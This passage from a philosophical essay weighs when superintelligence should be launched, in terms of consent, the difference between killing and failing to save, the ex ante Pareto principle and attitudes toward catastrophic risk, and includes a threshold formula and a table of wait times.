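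Nobody can get individual consent from 8 billion people the way a driver can from three passengers. Häggström discusses an argument by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that giving every person a veto would make large projects impossible and stop technological progress. Without a veto, Hansson argues, people couldn't opt out, so it would be wrong to speak of informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later criticism of Bostrom, he asks for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

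Majority support would make the decision much more legitimate, but the minority still wouldn't have consented. If 60% of people agreed to a launch, 3.2 billion others would face the risk without having accepted it. Roughly a quarter of people alive today are under 15 and couldn't vote. The leading AI companies are mostly American, and even an ideal American election would leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

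Still, letting people launch superintelligence without permission is worse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. If nobody needs permission, the launch date depends on whoever has the highest Faust parameter among those able to launch.

### Delay also needs a defence

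People who would accept the risk can make a similar complaint about waiting. A terminally ill patient who wants superintelligence this year doesn't consent to a ten-year pause, and will die during it. If everyone could veto both a launch and a delay, neither would be allowed. Requiring consent therefore favours waiting only if there is some reason to treat waiting as the default.

One possible reason is that launching would kill people, whereas waiting would only fail to save them. Barnett rejects this. He thinks a government that stops AI companies from speeding up medicine harms the patients who die as a result, just as someone who held a gun to a surgeon's head would harm the patient on the operating table. One of his critics replied that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure doesn't harm the people it would have saved, and that they couldn't sue, unlike people harmed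 by a factory that gave them cancer. The critic later granted that anyone who dies is harmed, but blamed the disease rather than the regulator.

Barnett is right that the retired scientist isn't a good comparison, because a regulator stops other people from working. But the surgeon in his own comparison endangers only the patient. Suppose the operation used a gas that might explode and kill everyone in the hospital. The patient might still die if someone stopped the operation, yet few people would think the patient had a right to be saved this way. Another participant similarly argued that the whole AI debate is about a cure's effects on other people.

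For the person who dies waiting, it makes no difference what we call it. The distinction matters for how heavily a decision-maker should weigh the two kinds of death. Suppose that a death caused by the launch counts k times as much as one that an earlier launch would have prevented. The launch-now threshold then becomes

p*(t) = (h(t) − m1)/(k × (h(t) + r))

where h(t) is again the rising death rate of the people alive today. The old threshold is simply divided by k. If safety improves by 10% a year, the results are:

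| How much more a death caused by the launch counts (k) | Wait from 20% | Risk at launch | Wait from 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 8.3 years | 8.3% | 14.8 years | 10.5% |
| Twice as much | 13.2 years | 5.0% | 19.8 years | 6.2% |
| Ten times as much | 24.8 years | 1.5% | 31.5 years | 1.8% |

Someone who thinks killing is twice as bad as failing to save someone should wait about five years longer to launch superintelligence. Even if they think it is ten times as bad, the best wait is still finite. Only an absolute rule against exposing others to a risk of death would forbid the launch forever, and that rule would also forbid driving.

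### If everyone stands to gain

Perhaps nobody needs to ask for consent if the gamble is good for each person. Economists call this reasoning the ex ante Pareto principle. If an option gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones, judged before anyone knows the outcome ("ex ante"), then it is better, and nobody seems to have grounds for complaint.

In the now-or-never model, a launch passes this test easily. At a 50% risk, an average 20-year-old goes from 57 expected years to 700, and an average 80-year-old from 8.5 to 700. But the argument has several conditions that are unlikely to hold:

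- Everyone has to get the benefit. Suppose that the risk is 10% and that one person in ten would never receive the new medicine. Nine people go from 40 expected years to 1,260, while the tenth goes from 40 to 36. The average rises enormously, but the tenth person now has a complaint. People who don't want a longer life are in much the same position.
- There has to be no better alternative for some of them. Once waiting is possible, the best date from a 50% risk is two years away for an 80-year-old and 27 years away for a 20-year-old. Any change of date between those two helps one and hurts the other.
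- People have to agree about the odds. Someone who thinks that a launch is 99% likely to kill everyone expects to lose most of their remaining life, and someone who puts the risk at 5% expects to gain more than a thousand years.

Developers and governments would partly remedy the tenth person's complaint if they could guarantee the treatment to everyone. More people would then gain from a launch, and the case for imposing the risk would be stronger. Compensation is otherwise difficult, because a failed launch would leave nobody to pay or be paid.

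The principle is also weaker than it sounds, because showing that a gamble is good for someone gives them a reason to agree to it but doesn't remove the need for their agreement. A patient may refuse an operation that would clearly improve their prospects, and the surgeon has to respect this.

### Does it matter that everyone would die together?

In the models, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as a lottery that is certain to kill 10% of people. But the lottery would leave billions of people in mourning, while the 10% chance might end humanity.

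People who want risk distributed fairly can end up favouring the gamble. Suppose that one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. Giving each of them an independent 50% risk would be fairer, but it creates a one-in-four chance that both die. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed more generally that anyone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, and who prefers equal risks, must accept a greater chance of very many deaths.

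Some safety rules instead treat large accidents as especially bad. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants, for instance, have set the maximum probability of an accident that kills 100 people at a hundredth of the maximum for one that kills ten. If we extended this rule to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about one chance in 64 billion trillion per year. No launch could meet that limit, though nobody wrote the rule with extinction in mind.

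The public doesn't seem to share this attitude to large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of whether people would rather avoid one big accident or many small ones with the same total deaths. They found more evidence against a special aversion to catastrophes than for it. But after an ordinary disaster, survivors can rebuild and have children.

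In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare a world with no catastrophe, one in which 80% of people die, and one in which everyone dies. Most thought that going from no deaths to 80% was a greater loss than going from 80% to everyone. Barnett cites this result as evidence that people don't find extinction uniquely bad. But many more participants did find it uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. So people who expect superintelligence to bring such a future have more reason than most to mind if everyone dies together.
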